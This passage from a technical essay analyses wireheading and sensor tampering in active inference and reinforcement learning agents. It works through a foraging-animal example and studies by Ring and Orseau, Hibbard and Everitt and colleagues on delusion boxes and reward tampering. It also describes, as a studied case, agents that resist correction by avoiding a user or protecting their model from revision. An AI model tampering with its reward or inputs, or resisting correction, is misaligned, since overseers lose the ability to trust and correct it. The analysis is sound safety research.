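| Homeostatic Room | No | Yes | Yes |
| Box that rewrites only sight and hearing | Yes | No, once hunger begins | No |
| Box that rewrites every signal | Yes | Yes | No |

The usual reply to the dark room problem deals with the top row, and a wider version that adds preferences for friends and hikes deals with the Homeostatic Room. If the agent also prefers certain signals from its own body, it will leave a box that shows it pleasant scenes while it starves. None of these replies addresses the bottom row, so a defence of real organisms has to explain why they are never in that position.

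### Signals from inside the body

The most promising explanation is that the most important preferences are over signals that are hard to forge. Kulveit told Filan that the literature uses "fixed priors" to give a predictive system such preferences. Evolution fixed the body temperature that the brain expects to sense. When the temperature falls, the brain cannot get used to the new reading, so the prediction error persists until the person does something about it.

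Kulveit guesses that this arrangement reflects the order in which the parts evolved. Early animals without energy-intensive brains already had control systems that encoded useful states of the body, for instance as chemicals in the blood. When a general-purpose predictive brain evolved, it could receive those older signals as inputs. He says DNA is too small to specify a career but could specify that an animal should seek food and a mate, stay in one piece and perhaps, in a social species, have high status. Animals learn other goals from experience. Someone who has learned to expect to be wearing a jacket when it is 10 °C outside will pick one up on the way out, so the expectation functions as a goal.

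This makes the body's signals a better anchor than the eyes in one important respect. A person can turn their eyes toward a picture of a cup, but can't redirect their glucose sensors to different blood. For most animals most of the time, the easiest way to change those sensors' readings is to eat.

That protection comes from where the sensors are, though, not from the prior being fixed. An agent whose readings disagree with its expectations can give up the expectation, change the condition or change the signal. A fixed prior rules out the first option, so the agent is under permanent pressure to change either the condition or the signal. An animal that could get used to a reading of Empty would have less reason to take the drug than one that couldn't.

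The brain can also alter the body's signals, as the placebo response shows. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite this response to show how far prediction extends. They treat it as an instance of optimistic prediction, in which a confident expectation of relief has effects as far down as the spinal cord. The injury that was causing the pain is still there. The effect has limits, since someone who expects too much relief is soon disappointed and becomes less confident about later expectations.

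Van de Cruys and colleagues also concede that there are "no fixed hierarchies" among predictions. In a hunger striker or a martyr, social or ideological expectations temporarily carry more precision than hunger signals. Sun and Firestone use similar cases to argue against unrevisable predictions. If "I drink water when I'm thirsty" were unrevisable, nobody could keep a religious fast or refuse unsafe water, and if we add an exception for each such case, the prediction only describes whatever people happen to do. Accurate hunger signals may therefore not be enough to prevent tampering. If commitment to a cause can outweigh them, a sufficiently absorbing forgery of something else the person cares about might too.

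Defenders can also point out that many active inference models have layers, with fast sensory detail at the bottom and slower, more abstract states higher up. A preference about the next ten years is harder to satisfy with a forged reading than a preference about the present visual field, because the forgery has to stay consistent for years. Such a preference makes tampering harder but doesn't remove the incentive, much like Alice's second preference in the LessWrong post about Clippy. Higher layers also represent what the lower layers have inferred, so their preferences are no longer strictly over observations, and their protection depends on the inference being sound. Kulveit expects some wishful thinking from any system built like this. For example, someone hoping to meet a friend might more easily see the friend's face in a stranger's.

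### What a tampered body costs the animal

An animal that deceives its stomach will die, and perhaps it can foresee this. Whether foresight protects it depends on how its model represents death and how far ahead it plans. Suppose that the animal from the worked example dies after three days without food, that foraging every day keeps it alive, and that a dead animal receives no gut reading at all. Suppose also that "no reading" is a possible observation with a preferred probability of 0.001, which leaves 0.9 for Full and 0.099 for Empty. If we add up the expected free energy day by day, the totals in nats are:

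| Days the animal counts | Forage every day | Take the drug every day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.470 | 0.316 |
| 4 | 0.627 | 7.224 |

An animal that looks three days ahead takes the drug. If it looks four days ahead, it forages instead, because taking the drug leads to an observation on the fourth day that it strongly disprefers. This result requires the model to include that observation. If the sum stopped at death, dying would lower the total, since every day alive adds to it.

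At these odds of finding food, each drugged day scores about 0.05 nats better than a day of foraging, so an animal that plans ahead does best by foraging just often enough to stay alive and taking the drug on all other days. The prospect of death gives it a reason to look after its body, but once it has done so, it has no reason to want an accurate gut signal.

The reply from survival works better for quick dangers than for slow ones. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter on the dark room debate, stresses that survival problems are often a matter of seconds, as when a lion approaches. An animal that forged a lion-free view would die within any planning horizon, whereas one that forged its senses while starving would survive much longer.

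Klein argues that a predictive system has no drives or reward signals and that correcting errors takes time. He quotes Conant and Ashby, who called control by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". Friston had cited the same paper in 2012 for its theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If Klein is right that motivation needs more than prediction, some of what keeps real animals fed may lie outside active inference, and their good behaviour would be weak evidence that observation preferences are safe.

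### Ring and Orseau's survival agent

Ring and Orseau also considered death. In the second half of their paper, they put the agent's program inside the inner environment, where both the agent and the environment can rewrite it. A separate, infinitely fast computer runs whatever the program has become. The agent is mortal in this setting because its program can be replaced by one that no longer pursues its goal.

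The observation now has two parts, (o″, c), where o″ is the delusion box's output and c is the agent's current program. Ring and Orseau define a survival agent that earns one point for each step on which c is identical to its original program, c₀. They think it "intuitively clear" that this agent will avoid the box's interference, because it values information about threats to its program and the box provides none. They don't prove this, and they name an exception. If the environment modifies any agent that does not use the box, the best survival agent will use it.

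The diagram of the arrangement explains why the agent is so well behaved. It labels o″ and c as separate signals, and according to its caption, the environment returns the agent's program. The box can therefore rewrite everything the agent sees except c, the one thing the agent cares about. Because c is also the program that the outside computer runs next, the reading and the condition it reports are the same thing. This is the purest form of a lossless likelihood, where preferences over observations and over states coincide.

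Suppose instead that the agent had only a sensor that reported on its program through the box. It could then earn its points by having the box print c₀ whatever happened to the real program, just as the reward-seeker prints a reward of 1. It would have to consider that it would lose control if something did replace its program, but a forged report would earn the same points as an honest one. The survival agent therefore stays honest because of its wiring, and the desire to survive would not be enough without it. A living body has nothing that corresponds exactly to c. Hunger and temperature signals come close when the nerves are intact and no drug is present, but they travel through tissue that can fail.

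Ring and Orseau's mortal reward-seeker shows how survival affects an agent whose preferred signal does pass through the box. In their special case, the agent's program can only be replaced by a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and has the box output zero. The agent receives the true reward alongside the altered one, so it loses no information by using the box. It has the box output a reward of 1 as long as its program is intact, and the reward stops if the simpleton takes over. It therefore earns a point exactly when the survival agent does, and Ring and Orseau conclude that the best versions of the two behave identically. The reward-seeker goes on deluding itself about its reward but protects its program so that it can continue, just as the foraging animal eats just enough to go on taking the drug.

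They are less certain about the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with its environment, or it might pursue its goal without the box if that is not too dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent has to choose between learning about threats, which means making prediction errors, and using the box, which leaves it unaware of them.

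Survival has drawbacks as a goal even when the agent is wired correctly. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores the program. Once a survival agent thinks it is likely enough to be in such an environment, it never takes that action again, so it would never find out if the environment later became harmless.

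### Selection against tampering and the incentive to tamper

The appeal to evolution can support two different conclusions. The first is that animals that forge their own signals leave fewer descendants, so they become rarer over time. The second is that, given an individual's preferences and model, no plan to forge a signal scores better than its best plan that involves no forgery. The first claim has much stronger evidence, but it does not imply the second.

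An animal's reproduction depends on being fed, whatever its gut signal is. In the worked example, an animal that samples its plans takes the drug about 51 percent of the time, so its chance of being fed on a given day falls from 0.7 to about 0.34. Selection against such animals would be severe. But selection could work in several ways, most of which would leave the form of the animal's goal unchanged. For example, it might favour animals that never go near the plant the drug comes from, or animals that plan further ahead.

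Natural selection might also favour animals that dislike the plant's taste. Suppose the drug is bitter, and the animal's preferences now assign probability 0.9 to a taste that is not bitter. If foraging never involves a bitter taste, this adds 0.11 nats to the risk of foraging and 2.30 to the risk of the drug. The animal now nearly always forages. Its preferences are still entirely over observations, and the added preference about taste protects it. If somebody purified the drug and removed the taste, the animal would choose as it did before it had this preference.

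In the 2012 dialogue, Friston says that an agent that keeps its free energy low at every moment also keeps it low over its lifetime, which ensures its fitness, and that evolution supplies the priors that make this work. In his account, organisms that gather signals they can predict keep to familiar paths through the physical and physiological variables on which their lives depend. This assumes that the signals track the variables. Tampering breaks that connection, so the drugged animal has predictable signals while its body fails.

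A defender could answer that a failing body ends in highly improbable states, and that the principle covers those too. This is fair as a description of which systems last. But the animal chooses between plans by the observations it predicts within its planning horizon, so its eventual disintegration affects the choice only if its model and preferences account for it.

Selection can also protect a species only against forgeries it has actually met. Kulveit's answer to the picture of the cup was that convincing fakes are rare. If that is why people are mostly honest with themselves, evolution may have had few chances to make them robust to good fakes, which fits his concession about wireheading traps. An artificial agent with preferences over its inputs starts without this history. A designer could do the selecting instead, as Friston remarked about camera robots, but would have to judge the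 robots by their films, because the one in front of the tartan flag might have the lowest average free energy.

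## The reply from curiosity: does the value of information keep the senses honest?

The camera robot in front of the tartan flag learns nothing because it can already predict the next picture. This made no difference to Thornton's robots, which minimised only surprise, but expected free energy also rewards information gain. Defenders of the theory can therefore argue that a falsified sense carries no information about the world, so an agent that values information has a reason to keep its senses intact. Much the same reason kept Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent from relying on the delusion box, but an active inference agent also has to weigh that reason against pragmatic value.

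### What learning is worth to the foraging animal

The example of the animal choosing between foraging and the drug shows how much protection curiosity provides. If the animal forages, it does not know whether it will be fed until it receives the gut signal. The signal removes all of this uncertainty, so the information gain is the entropy of its prior, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. With p at 0.7, this is 0.611 nats. For the drug, the information gain is zero.

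Let c be the probability that the animal's preferences give to reading Full. The drug replaces a 1 − p chance of reading Empty with a certain Full, and each such replacement is worth ln c − ln(1 − c). The drug's lead in pragmatic value is therefore (1 − p) ln(c/(1 − c)). The drug has the lower expected free energy when this lead exceeds H(p), or equivalently when

ln(c/(1 − c)) > H(p)/(1 − p)

If the animal considered only pragmatic value, it would take the drug whenever it preferred Full to Empty, that is, for any c above 0.5. If it also considers information gain, it takes the drug only when c is above about 0.885. The last column below gives the chance that the animal takes the drug if it samples its plans as Parr and Friston describe.

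| Preference for Full | Drug's lead in pragmatic value | Foraging's lead in information gain | Better plan | Chance of taking the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.122 | 0.611 | Forage | 38% |
| 0.8 | 0.416 | 0.611 | Forage | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.659 | 0.611 | Drug | 51% |
| 0.99 | 1.379 | 0.611 | Drug | 68% |
| 0.999 | 2.072 | 0.611 | Drug | 81% |

So curiosity keeps an animal with mild preferences honest. But the third column never changes. A signal with n possible readings can carry at most ln n nats, or 0.693 nats for two readings. The pull of the drug has no such limit, because it keeps growing as the preference gets sharper. Planning over more days doesn't help, since both columns add up day by day and their ratio stays the same.

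Better foraging raises the threshold, to 0.963 when the animal succeeds nine times in ten and 0.996 when it succeeds 99 times in 100. But even a very good forager will choose the drug if its preference is sharp enough. When p is close to 1, this happens once the odds c/(1 − c) exceed roughly 2.72/(1 − p). An animal that preferred Full at a million to one would give up foraging if it expected to fail more than about three times in a million.

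This makes curiosity hard to combine with the reply from fixed priors, which relies on innately precise homeostatic predictions. Curiosity protects the animal only if the preferences these predictions encode are soft.

Soft preferences have another drawback, because minimising risk means matching the target distribution rather than getting the favourite reading as often as possible. With c at 0.8, a patch that provides food four days in five has an expected free energy of zero, while a patch that always provides food has one of 0.223. An animal that minimises expected free energy would therefore prefer the less reliable patch. Its weaker preference for a full stomach would be part of the reason it didn't deceive its senses.

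### A false reading is perfectly predictable

The ambiguity term does not discourage this kind of tampering, although it does penalise plans that lead to states where the senses are noisy. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the reading would be if the agent knew the state, whereas tampering leaves the agent uncertain about the state once it has the reading. A thermometer stuck at 21 °C has zero ambiguity, because anyone who knows that it is stuck can predict its reading exactly, yet the reading gives no information about the room's temperature.

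Champion and colleagues describe ambiguity as steering the agent toward states in which it knows what it will observe. The drugged state fits that description better than most honest ones, and the noisier the honest signal, the more ambiguity pushes the animal toward the drug. Suppose the undrugged gut signal is right nine times in ten, and c is 0.9 as before. Foraging then has a risk of 0.211 and an ambiguity of 0.325, for a total of 0.536, up from 0.154 when the signal was perfect. The drug still scores 0.105. The animal now takes the drug 61 percent of the time, and the preference at which the drug starts to win falls from 0.885 to about 0.717.

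### When the animal already knows

So far the animal has had to choose before it knew how the day's foraging would go. Suppose instead that it decides about the drug after seeing whether it has caught anything. On a bad day it already knows that it is hungry. Without the drug, its gut signal would certainly read Empty, so leaving the signal alone scores −ln 0.1, or 2.303, against 0.105 for the drug. The animal takes the drug nine times in ten. Neither option provides any information, and the threshold drops back to 0.5.

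An animal like this does best by foraging, looking at its catch, and taking the drug if it has nothing. It learns by looking whether it has food, and the drug then gives it the gut reading it prefers. The information term measures what the animal learns about the world by any route, so it does not specifically protect the sense that the preferences are about. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker similarly forged its reward while it went on observing everything else.

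Curiosity also runs out. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, remarks that in many partially observed problems (POMDPs), where the agent cannot see the state directly, the value of information falls to zero within a few steps. The rewards for learning the model's own parameters also shrink once the agent has seen enough to be confident of them. Curiosity lasts longer in a changing world, where the animal has to find out the state of its stomach again each day, but it still runs out in a stable, well-understood world, and sooner for an agent that is good at learning.

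Before that point, curiosity about parameters can favour taking the drug. The example assumed that the animal knew exactly what the drug did. If it had never tried the drug, taking it once would be informative, so an agent that valued learning about its own likelihood would have a reason to experiment. After a few doses the drug would no longer be novel, but the animal would have learned that the drug reliably produces Full.

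### Is the information term derived or added?

The reply is appealing partly because curiosity is supposed to come with the theory. Designers of other artificial agents often add an exploration bonus by hand, whereas in active inference the bonus is supposed to follow from the single principle of minimising free energy. If so, an agent built on that principle would have some protection against tampering even if its designer never thought to add any.

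In the usual argument, given by Parr and Friston, an agent's actions fulfil its prior beliefs, including those about its own plans. If the agent also minimises free energy, the only belief it can consistently hold about its plans is that it will choose the ones that minimise free energy. Since the future observations have not arrived, it has to judge plans by their expected free energy.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept that reasoning as far as it goes and ask which quantity deserves to be called the free energy of the future. They require it to have the two properties that make variational free energy useful: it should measure the divergence between the agent's posterior beliefs and its model, and it should be an upper bound on surprise. The quantity that meets both conditions, which they call the Free Energy of the Future (FEF), looks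 very much like expected free energy:

FEF = E( ln Q(s|o) − ln T(o,s) )

G = E( ln Q(s|π) − ln T(o,s) )

Here T(o,s) combines the preferred observations with the beliefs that each would produce. FEF contains the beliefs the agent would hold after observing, while G contains the beliefs it holds beforehand. The average difference between them is information gain, so G equals FEF minus information gain. Millidge and his co-authors conclude that the information gain term in G is "present by construction" and does not follow from minimising free energy into the future. When they split FEF into accuracy and complexity, they find that information gain increases FEF, so an agent minimising FEF would explore as little as it could.

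The choice affects when the animal takes the drug. If its beliefs are exact, FEF reduces to expected surprise under its preferences, which is the negative of pragmatic value. An animal that minimised FEF would therefore take the drug at any c above 0.5.

They also offer a replacement, the Free Energy of the Expected Future, which is the divergence between everything the agent predicts and everything it wants. It keeps the information gain and has a clearer rationale, but it protects slightly less well against tampering. When the preferences are over observations, it reduces to risk over observations with no ambiguity term, so the drug that makes the signal read Full at random nine times in ten scores zero, the best possible score.

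Parr and Friston give one of several published answers, in the same paper as the usual argument. They treat future observations as hidden states that the agent has to infer. They say expected free energy then comes "for free", since a single generalised free energy covers past and future. In this version, preferences make the agent's predictions optimistic, and the score favours plans that reach the preferred outcomes without violating the agent's beliefs about how states change or produce observations. The drug's effects are consistent with both sets of beliefs, at least for an animal that knows how the drug works.

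*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) agrees with the critics on the main point. It finds that the standard expression for expected free energy is not the expected value of a variational free energy, and that the literature generally adopts it because its two parts have a natural interpretation. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) restates the defence that expected free energy combines two established ideas of optimal behaviour, Bayesian decision theory for choosing well and optimal experimental design for learning well. That is a good reason to want both terms, but it doesn't show that one principle yields them.

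The most developed answer is *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), which proves that ordinary variational free energy splits into the expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a complexity term. The proof requires the agent's model to include extra factors called epistemic priors, alongside its preferences. A 2026 paper of the same title explains that these priors account for the risk, ambiguity and novelty terms. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), which describes the approach as changing the model while keeping the objective, extends the construction to agents that are learning their model's parameters.

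This brings planning and perception under one objective, as Millidge and his co-authors wanted. But each epistemic prior is built from the agent's own current beliefs, in exactly the form needed to recover the information term. The designer has still added the curiosity, and an agent whose model lacked these priors would still minimise free energy without it.

*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) makes the addition explicit. Its agent minimises a more tractable free energy, subject to the constraint that future observations carry at least as much information about states and parameters as the entropy of the agent's goal. For one setting of the constraint's multiplier, the result matches expected free energy. However, the constraint seems to loosen as the goal becomes more definite, so an agent with a very definite goal would have to learn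 almost nothing. A preference of 0.9 for Full has an entropy of 0.325 nats, which falls to 0.056 for a preference of 0.99 and 0.008 for 0.999.

The arithmetic of the foraging example is the same whichever side is right, but the answer affects how much we can assume about an unfamiliar agent. If the information term is an addition, a designer can leave it out or weaken it, and anyone who uses it to explain why animals don't tamper with their senses needs separate evidence that animals have it.

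### What an ideal agent would pay for information

Wei sets aside the term's origin and asks what it does for an agent that wants reward. His benchmark is the Bayes-optimal agent, which plans knowing that it will update its beliefs as observations arrive. It explores without any bonus, because what it learns helps it earn more reward later. A naive agent plans as though it will learn nothing more. The value of information is the difference between what the two agents earn.

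Standard expected free energy scores a plan as the naive agent does, then adds information gain. Wei proves upper limits on how much reward the naive and active inference agents lose relative to the ideal agent, and the active inference agent's limit is lower by an amount proportional to the information gain. The added term therefore works as a rough substitute for the planning that the agent does not do. The result rests on strong assumptions, including that every step provides at least 2 nats of information. A signal needs at least eight possible readings to provide that much, so the guarantee does not cover an animal whose gut reads only Full or Empty. The limits also describe worst cases, so the active inference agent could still lose more reward than the naive one in a particular problem.

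On Wei's interpretation, information gain stands in for the value of information, which weakens the case for curiosity as a safeguard. Information has no value to an animal that has the drug and cares only about its gut signal. The drug produces the favourite reading whatever the state of the stomach, so no observation could improve the animal's choice, and an ideal agent would take the drug. The active inference agent sometimes forages only because information gain overstates the value of information to it, so a better planner with the same preferences would take the drug more often.

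The same paper shows how sharp preferences remove the effect. Wei writes the preferred distribution as proportional to exp(λR), where R is a reward for each observation and λ sets how sharply the agent prefers the rewarding ones. Measured in units of reward, information gain has a weight of 1/λ. In the foraging example, if Full is worth one unit more than Empty, λ is ln(c/(1 − c)) and the agent chooses the drug when λ exceeds H(p)/(1 − p), which is the rule derived above. The weight on information falls from 0.46 at c = 0.9 to 0.14 at c = 0.999, and approaches zero as λ grows. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that, with exact inference and known transition probabilities, active inference in this limit maximises reward one step ahead, and that a recursive version does so over longer horizons.

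Wei recommends setting λ so that reward outweighs information, since otherwise the agent may be distracted from its task. If the agent can alter its reward signal, following this advice makes tampering more attractive.

### Performance against exploration in a small grid

Torresan and colleagues tested how the form of a goal affects what an agent learns. Their agents start in the top left corner of the three-by-three grid. Each episode lasts five steps, which allows four moves, just enough to reach the opposite corner. Each agent evaluates all 256 possible sequences of four moves, six of which reach that corner. It knows which square it is on but must learn what its moves do. It has no record of its past moves, so it must infer those too.

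The agents with both hard and intermediate goals did best, and all settled on one route and kept to it. Those with soft and intermediate goals took longer, and their success rate dipped below 100 percent in several later episodes. The performance of agents without intermediate goals improved, collapsed at around episode 50, and then recovered, after which at least 60 percent reached the corner in most episodes. These agents were on the goal square 15 percent of the time with soft goals and 14.2 percent with hard ones; the maximum is apparently 20 percent, or one step in five. But they found all six routes, and Torresan and colleagues suggest that their wider exploration might make them more robust if a route were blocked.

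The collapse happens because, under a hard goal, a plan whose outcome is unknown has a lower risk than a plan the agent knows will fail. Suppose the target gives the goal square a probability of 0.992 and each of the other eight 0.001. A plan certain to end on a wrong square has a risk of 6.91, while one that might end anywhere has a risk of 3.94. Plans the agents had rarely tried therefore began to look better than they were. The agents still did fairly well because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans with that move next, instead of following the single most probable plan. Torresan and colleagues describe the effect as an extra drive to explore, arising from risk itself. It would also apply to an untried way of altering a sensor, provided the agent was unsure what would follow.

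These agents had preferences over states and saw their own square directly, so they had no sensor to tamper with, and results from a grid of nine squares may not generalise. Without intermediate goals, it made little difference whether goals were hard or soft, so the experiment does not confirm that sharp goals alone suppress learning, but it does show that detailed guidance can take the place of exploration. A designer who wants dependable performance has good reason to provide that guidance, and an agent that follows it closely will gain less from keeping its senses informative.

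## The case for placing preferences on states of the world

Fixed priors, the prospect of death and curiosity all make the drug less attractive but leave the animal's goal tied to its gut signal. Another remedy is to change the goal, so that the animal wants to be fed and not just to have the signal read Full. It then gains nothing from a drug that changes only the signal. In active inference, this means defining the target distribution over hidden states. Researchers who study idealised agents reached the same idea separately, while looking for an agent that would refuse the delusion box.

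### Dogs in the kitchen

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) responds to two papers from the same year, one by Ring and Orseau and the other by Daniel Dewey. In Hibbard's summary, Dewey argued that reward-seeking agents would alter their environments to collect reward without doing what their designers intended. Dewey's agent instead holds a pool of candidate utility functions and learns how much weight to give each, whereas Hibbard kept a single utility function and changed what it applies to.

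His argument begins with his dogs, which are out of sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judges that they are reasonably happy, using a mental model built from past observations. Because he cares about the dogs, he has a reason to avoid any delusion that would stop him from knowing how they are. A film on television also shows him false scenes, but he knows that it is make-believe, so it changes his mental model of a fictional world and not of the real one.

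Hibbard turns this into a calculation with two steps. The agent first infers from its experience the most probable model of its environment, q. It then computes the utility of its history h, which contains every action it has taken and every observation it has received:

u(h) = Σ P(z|h, q) · u(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the model's hidden states, and the sum runs over all such histories. The agent infers from its observations how probable each history is, then averages the utility over the histories using those probabilities.

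Ring and Orseau's agents compute utility from observations alone, but Hibbard thinks it essential that his agents compute it from their actions too. An agent that knows it has switched on a delusion box also knows that later readings are no evidence about the world. The drugged animal likewise read Full and still believed it was hungry, but that belief had no effect on its score. Hibbard's utility is an average over such beliefs. His later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that such a utility function must take the whole history as input, because the model does.

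Hibbard tests the idea on two small environments. The first has three hidden variables, each true or false, which repeat a cycle of seven patterns, with a 1 percent chance of a disturbance at every step. The agent sees two of the variables and earns a point whenever it sets a switch to match the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite what it sees with any values.

The hidden variable copies the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching always knows it. After one step of overwriting its readings, the agent would have to extrapolate the cycle and would be right 99 percent of the time. If it went on overwriting them, its accuracy would fall towards 50 percent. It would gain nothing in return, because it places no value on any reading in itself. Hibbard proves that this agent does not use the box.

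The second environment is a harder test because the agent's utility depends on a variable it does see. The agent earns a point when it correctly bets on the variable's next value, which the environment redraws at random every fourth step. Setting its reading to agree with every bet would earn the agent nothing extra, because it learned during training that the reading and the variable are different things. When it overwrote the reading for a step or two, the old value came back afterward, so something must have been storing it. In the long run, an agent that leaves its reading unaltered scores 0.875 on average, and one that keeps the box on scores 0.5.

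Information is useful to these agents because their points depend on the state of the world, whereas it was not useful to an ideal planner with a reliable drug. Hibbard notes an exception in deterministic environments, where an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without looking. Such an agent has no reason to keep observing, and no reason to forge anything either.

### Rewards from observations and rewards from beliefs

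Hibbard says that he gives examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for general conditions under which an agent has an incentive to tamper. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. They draw a causal diagram and look for a path of arrows from the agent's action, through the thing it might tamper with, to its reward. If no such path exists, the agent has no incentive to tamper, but the existence of a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

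One case Everitt and colleagues consider is tampering with the input to the reward function. A hypothetical self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. In their worked example, a robot on a grid sees only four squares at a time and earns reward for each diamond in its latest view of a goal area. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a picture to its camera lens. The robot earns the most by covering all four squares of its view with fakes and then going to look at the goal area. They note that the incentive to tamper is weaker when the robot has to steer by the same camera, and stronger when the reward function has a separate input.

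They give two remedies. In the first, the reward depends on the full record of actions and observations, which Dewey called observation-utility maximisation. This record shows that the robot visited the square with the fakes. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, then there is a reward function that rewards only that way of acting. For the robot, it would reward taking one step up, one step right and then staying put. This proves that the remedy is possible but helps little in practice, because a designer who knew the right steps could simply program them.

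Their second remedy comes from Hibbard. The agent's predictive model summarises the past in a belief state, for instance a probability for each arrangement of the diamonds, and the reward function takes that belief as its input. Observations then matter only as evidence about the world. The robot sees the real diamonds before it adds any fakes, and it knows when it adds one, so its belief can still track the real diamonds while its camera shows four fake ones.

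Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a reward based on histories can encourage any task that a reward based on beliefs can. This makes the choice between observations and states look less metaphysical, because either way the agent has only its record of actions and observations to go on. An agent with preferences over states evaluates that record after inference has separated the genuine readings from the forged ones, a step that an agent with preferences over its latest reading skips.

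The remedy works only if observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done, because otherwise the belief will contain no information about it. The reward function must also match how the model encodes its belief. If one model encodes "90 percent sure of state 1" as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained model encodes it as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function will encourage opposite behaviour.

### Judging a plan before carrying it out

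All these arguments depend on when the agent evaluates a plan and what it uses to evaluate it. Before the animal acts, it uses its present model to predict that the drug will leave its stomach empty and its gut signal reading Full. If its present goal is to be fed, the plan fails to meet that goal, however satisfied the animal might feel afterwards.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife. He cares about both now, so he counts that change as a bad consequence. An agent that considered only how content it would be afterwards, by whatever standards it had then, would see nothing wrong with becoming addicted. Hibbard had already proved a version of this for agents that can rewrite themselves, assuming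 that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program. Such an agent scores every possible rewrite with its existing utility function, so it never finds a new utility function strictly better than the one it has.

Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with perhaps the earliest use of the same device, which they call current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function). The agent simulates future trajectories and scores them with its current reward function. They illustrate it with a grid in which the reward function initially rewards rocks, although the user wants diamonds. Passing the user corrects this error, but the agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward maximiser makes the rewards for both rocks and diamonds positive and collects everything.

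An agent that scores the future by its present reward function does not do that, but its behaviour depends on whether it foresees that a changed reward function would change its later actions. If it does, it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks, because it would stop gathering them once corrected. If it plans as though its present goal will always determine its actions, it neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

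The same split applies to an agent rewarded for its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues find that an agent that anticipates changes to its own later behaviour may have an incentive to protect its predictive model from any revision. An agent that ignores such changes has no incentive to influence the model, if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. So the step that protects against tampering can also make an agent resist correction, and a designer has to decide which matters more.

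The idea soon became a standard assumption in writing about advanced AI. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, for example, sets reward maximisers aside because they may wirehead. It instead assumes a utility function "that encodes value for states of affairs", citing Dewey and Hibbard.

### Risk over states in the foraging example

Active inference can do the same by replacing risk over observations with risk over states. Suppose the animal's target now gives probability 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry, the probabilities it previously gave to reading Full and reading Empty. The gut signal is accurate unless the animal takes the drug.

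| | Forage | Take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over the gut reading | 0.154 | 0.105 |
| Risk over the stomach | 0.154 | 2.303 |

Foraging scores the same as before, because an accurate signal reads Full as often as the animal is fed. The drug leaves the animal certainly hungry, an outcome with probability 0.1 under the target, so the drug's risk rises to ln(1/0.1), or 2.303 nats, and the animal forages. It now forages whenever it has any chance of finding food, whereas under observation preferences it took the drug if that chance was below about 74 percent.

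Sharpening the preference also has the opposite effect from before. The table shows the chance that an animal takes the drug if it samples its plans as before and foraging succeeds seven times in ten.

| Strength of the preference | Preference for reading Full | Preference for being fed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 38% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 51% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 68% | 2% |
| 0.999 | 81% | 0.4% |

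Precise homeostatic priors, which made curiosity useless as a safeguard, therefore become a safeguard when they apply to the body instead of its signals. With mild preferences the animal still takes the drug fairly often, but only because it samples from its possible plans instead of always choosing the best one.

### Which observation preferences can state preferences produce?

Da Costa and colleagues treat the two kinds of risk as nearly interchangeable, which might suggest that a designer could write the preferences in whichever form is convenient and translate. Champion and colleagues show that the translation often fails. Suppose an agent has both kinds of preference, and its target uses the same likelihood as its model. The preferred probability of each observation must then be an average of its probabilities in the various states, weighted by how much the agent wants each state:

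T(o) = Σ P(o|s) · T(s)

The right-hand side always gives a proper distribution, so any state preferences lead to exactly one set of observation preferences. But some observation preferences don't correspond to any valid state preferences. Champion and colleagues consider two states that produce the first observation with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. An agent that wants this observation with probability 0.8 would need to want the first state with probability 2 and the second with probability −1. Rescaling those numbers doesn't help, because they are the only solution. Any mixture of the two states gives the observation a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

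Now suppose an animal's gut signal is noisy, so that Full appears with probability 0.9 when the animal is fed and 0.2 when it is hungry. If the animal wants to be fed with probability x, its preferred probability of Full is 0.2 + 0.7x, which can't exceed 0.9. A target of 0.95 would require x to be about 1.07. An animal fed every day would still see Empty one day in ten, so it can't consistently want to see Full 95 percent of the time as a result of being fed.

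Adding the drug changes what is possible. Suppose the model contains a drugged state in which Full is certain, and the target gives it probability d. The highest preferred probability of Full comes from putting everything else on being fed:

0.9 × (1 − d) + d = 0.9 + 0.1d

For this to reach 0.95, d must be at least 0.5, so the animal must want to be drugged at least half of the time. If d is exactly 0.5, the other half must all fall on being fed. A target of 0.99 would need d to be at least 0.9. The designer may have meant only to give the animal a strong preference for a reassuring gut signal, but state preferences can produce either target only by putting at least half their weight on a state in which that signal is broken.

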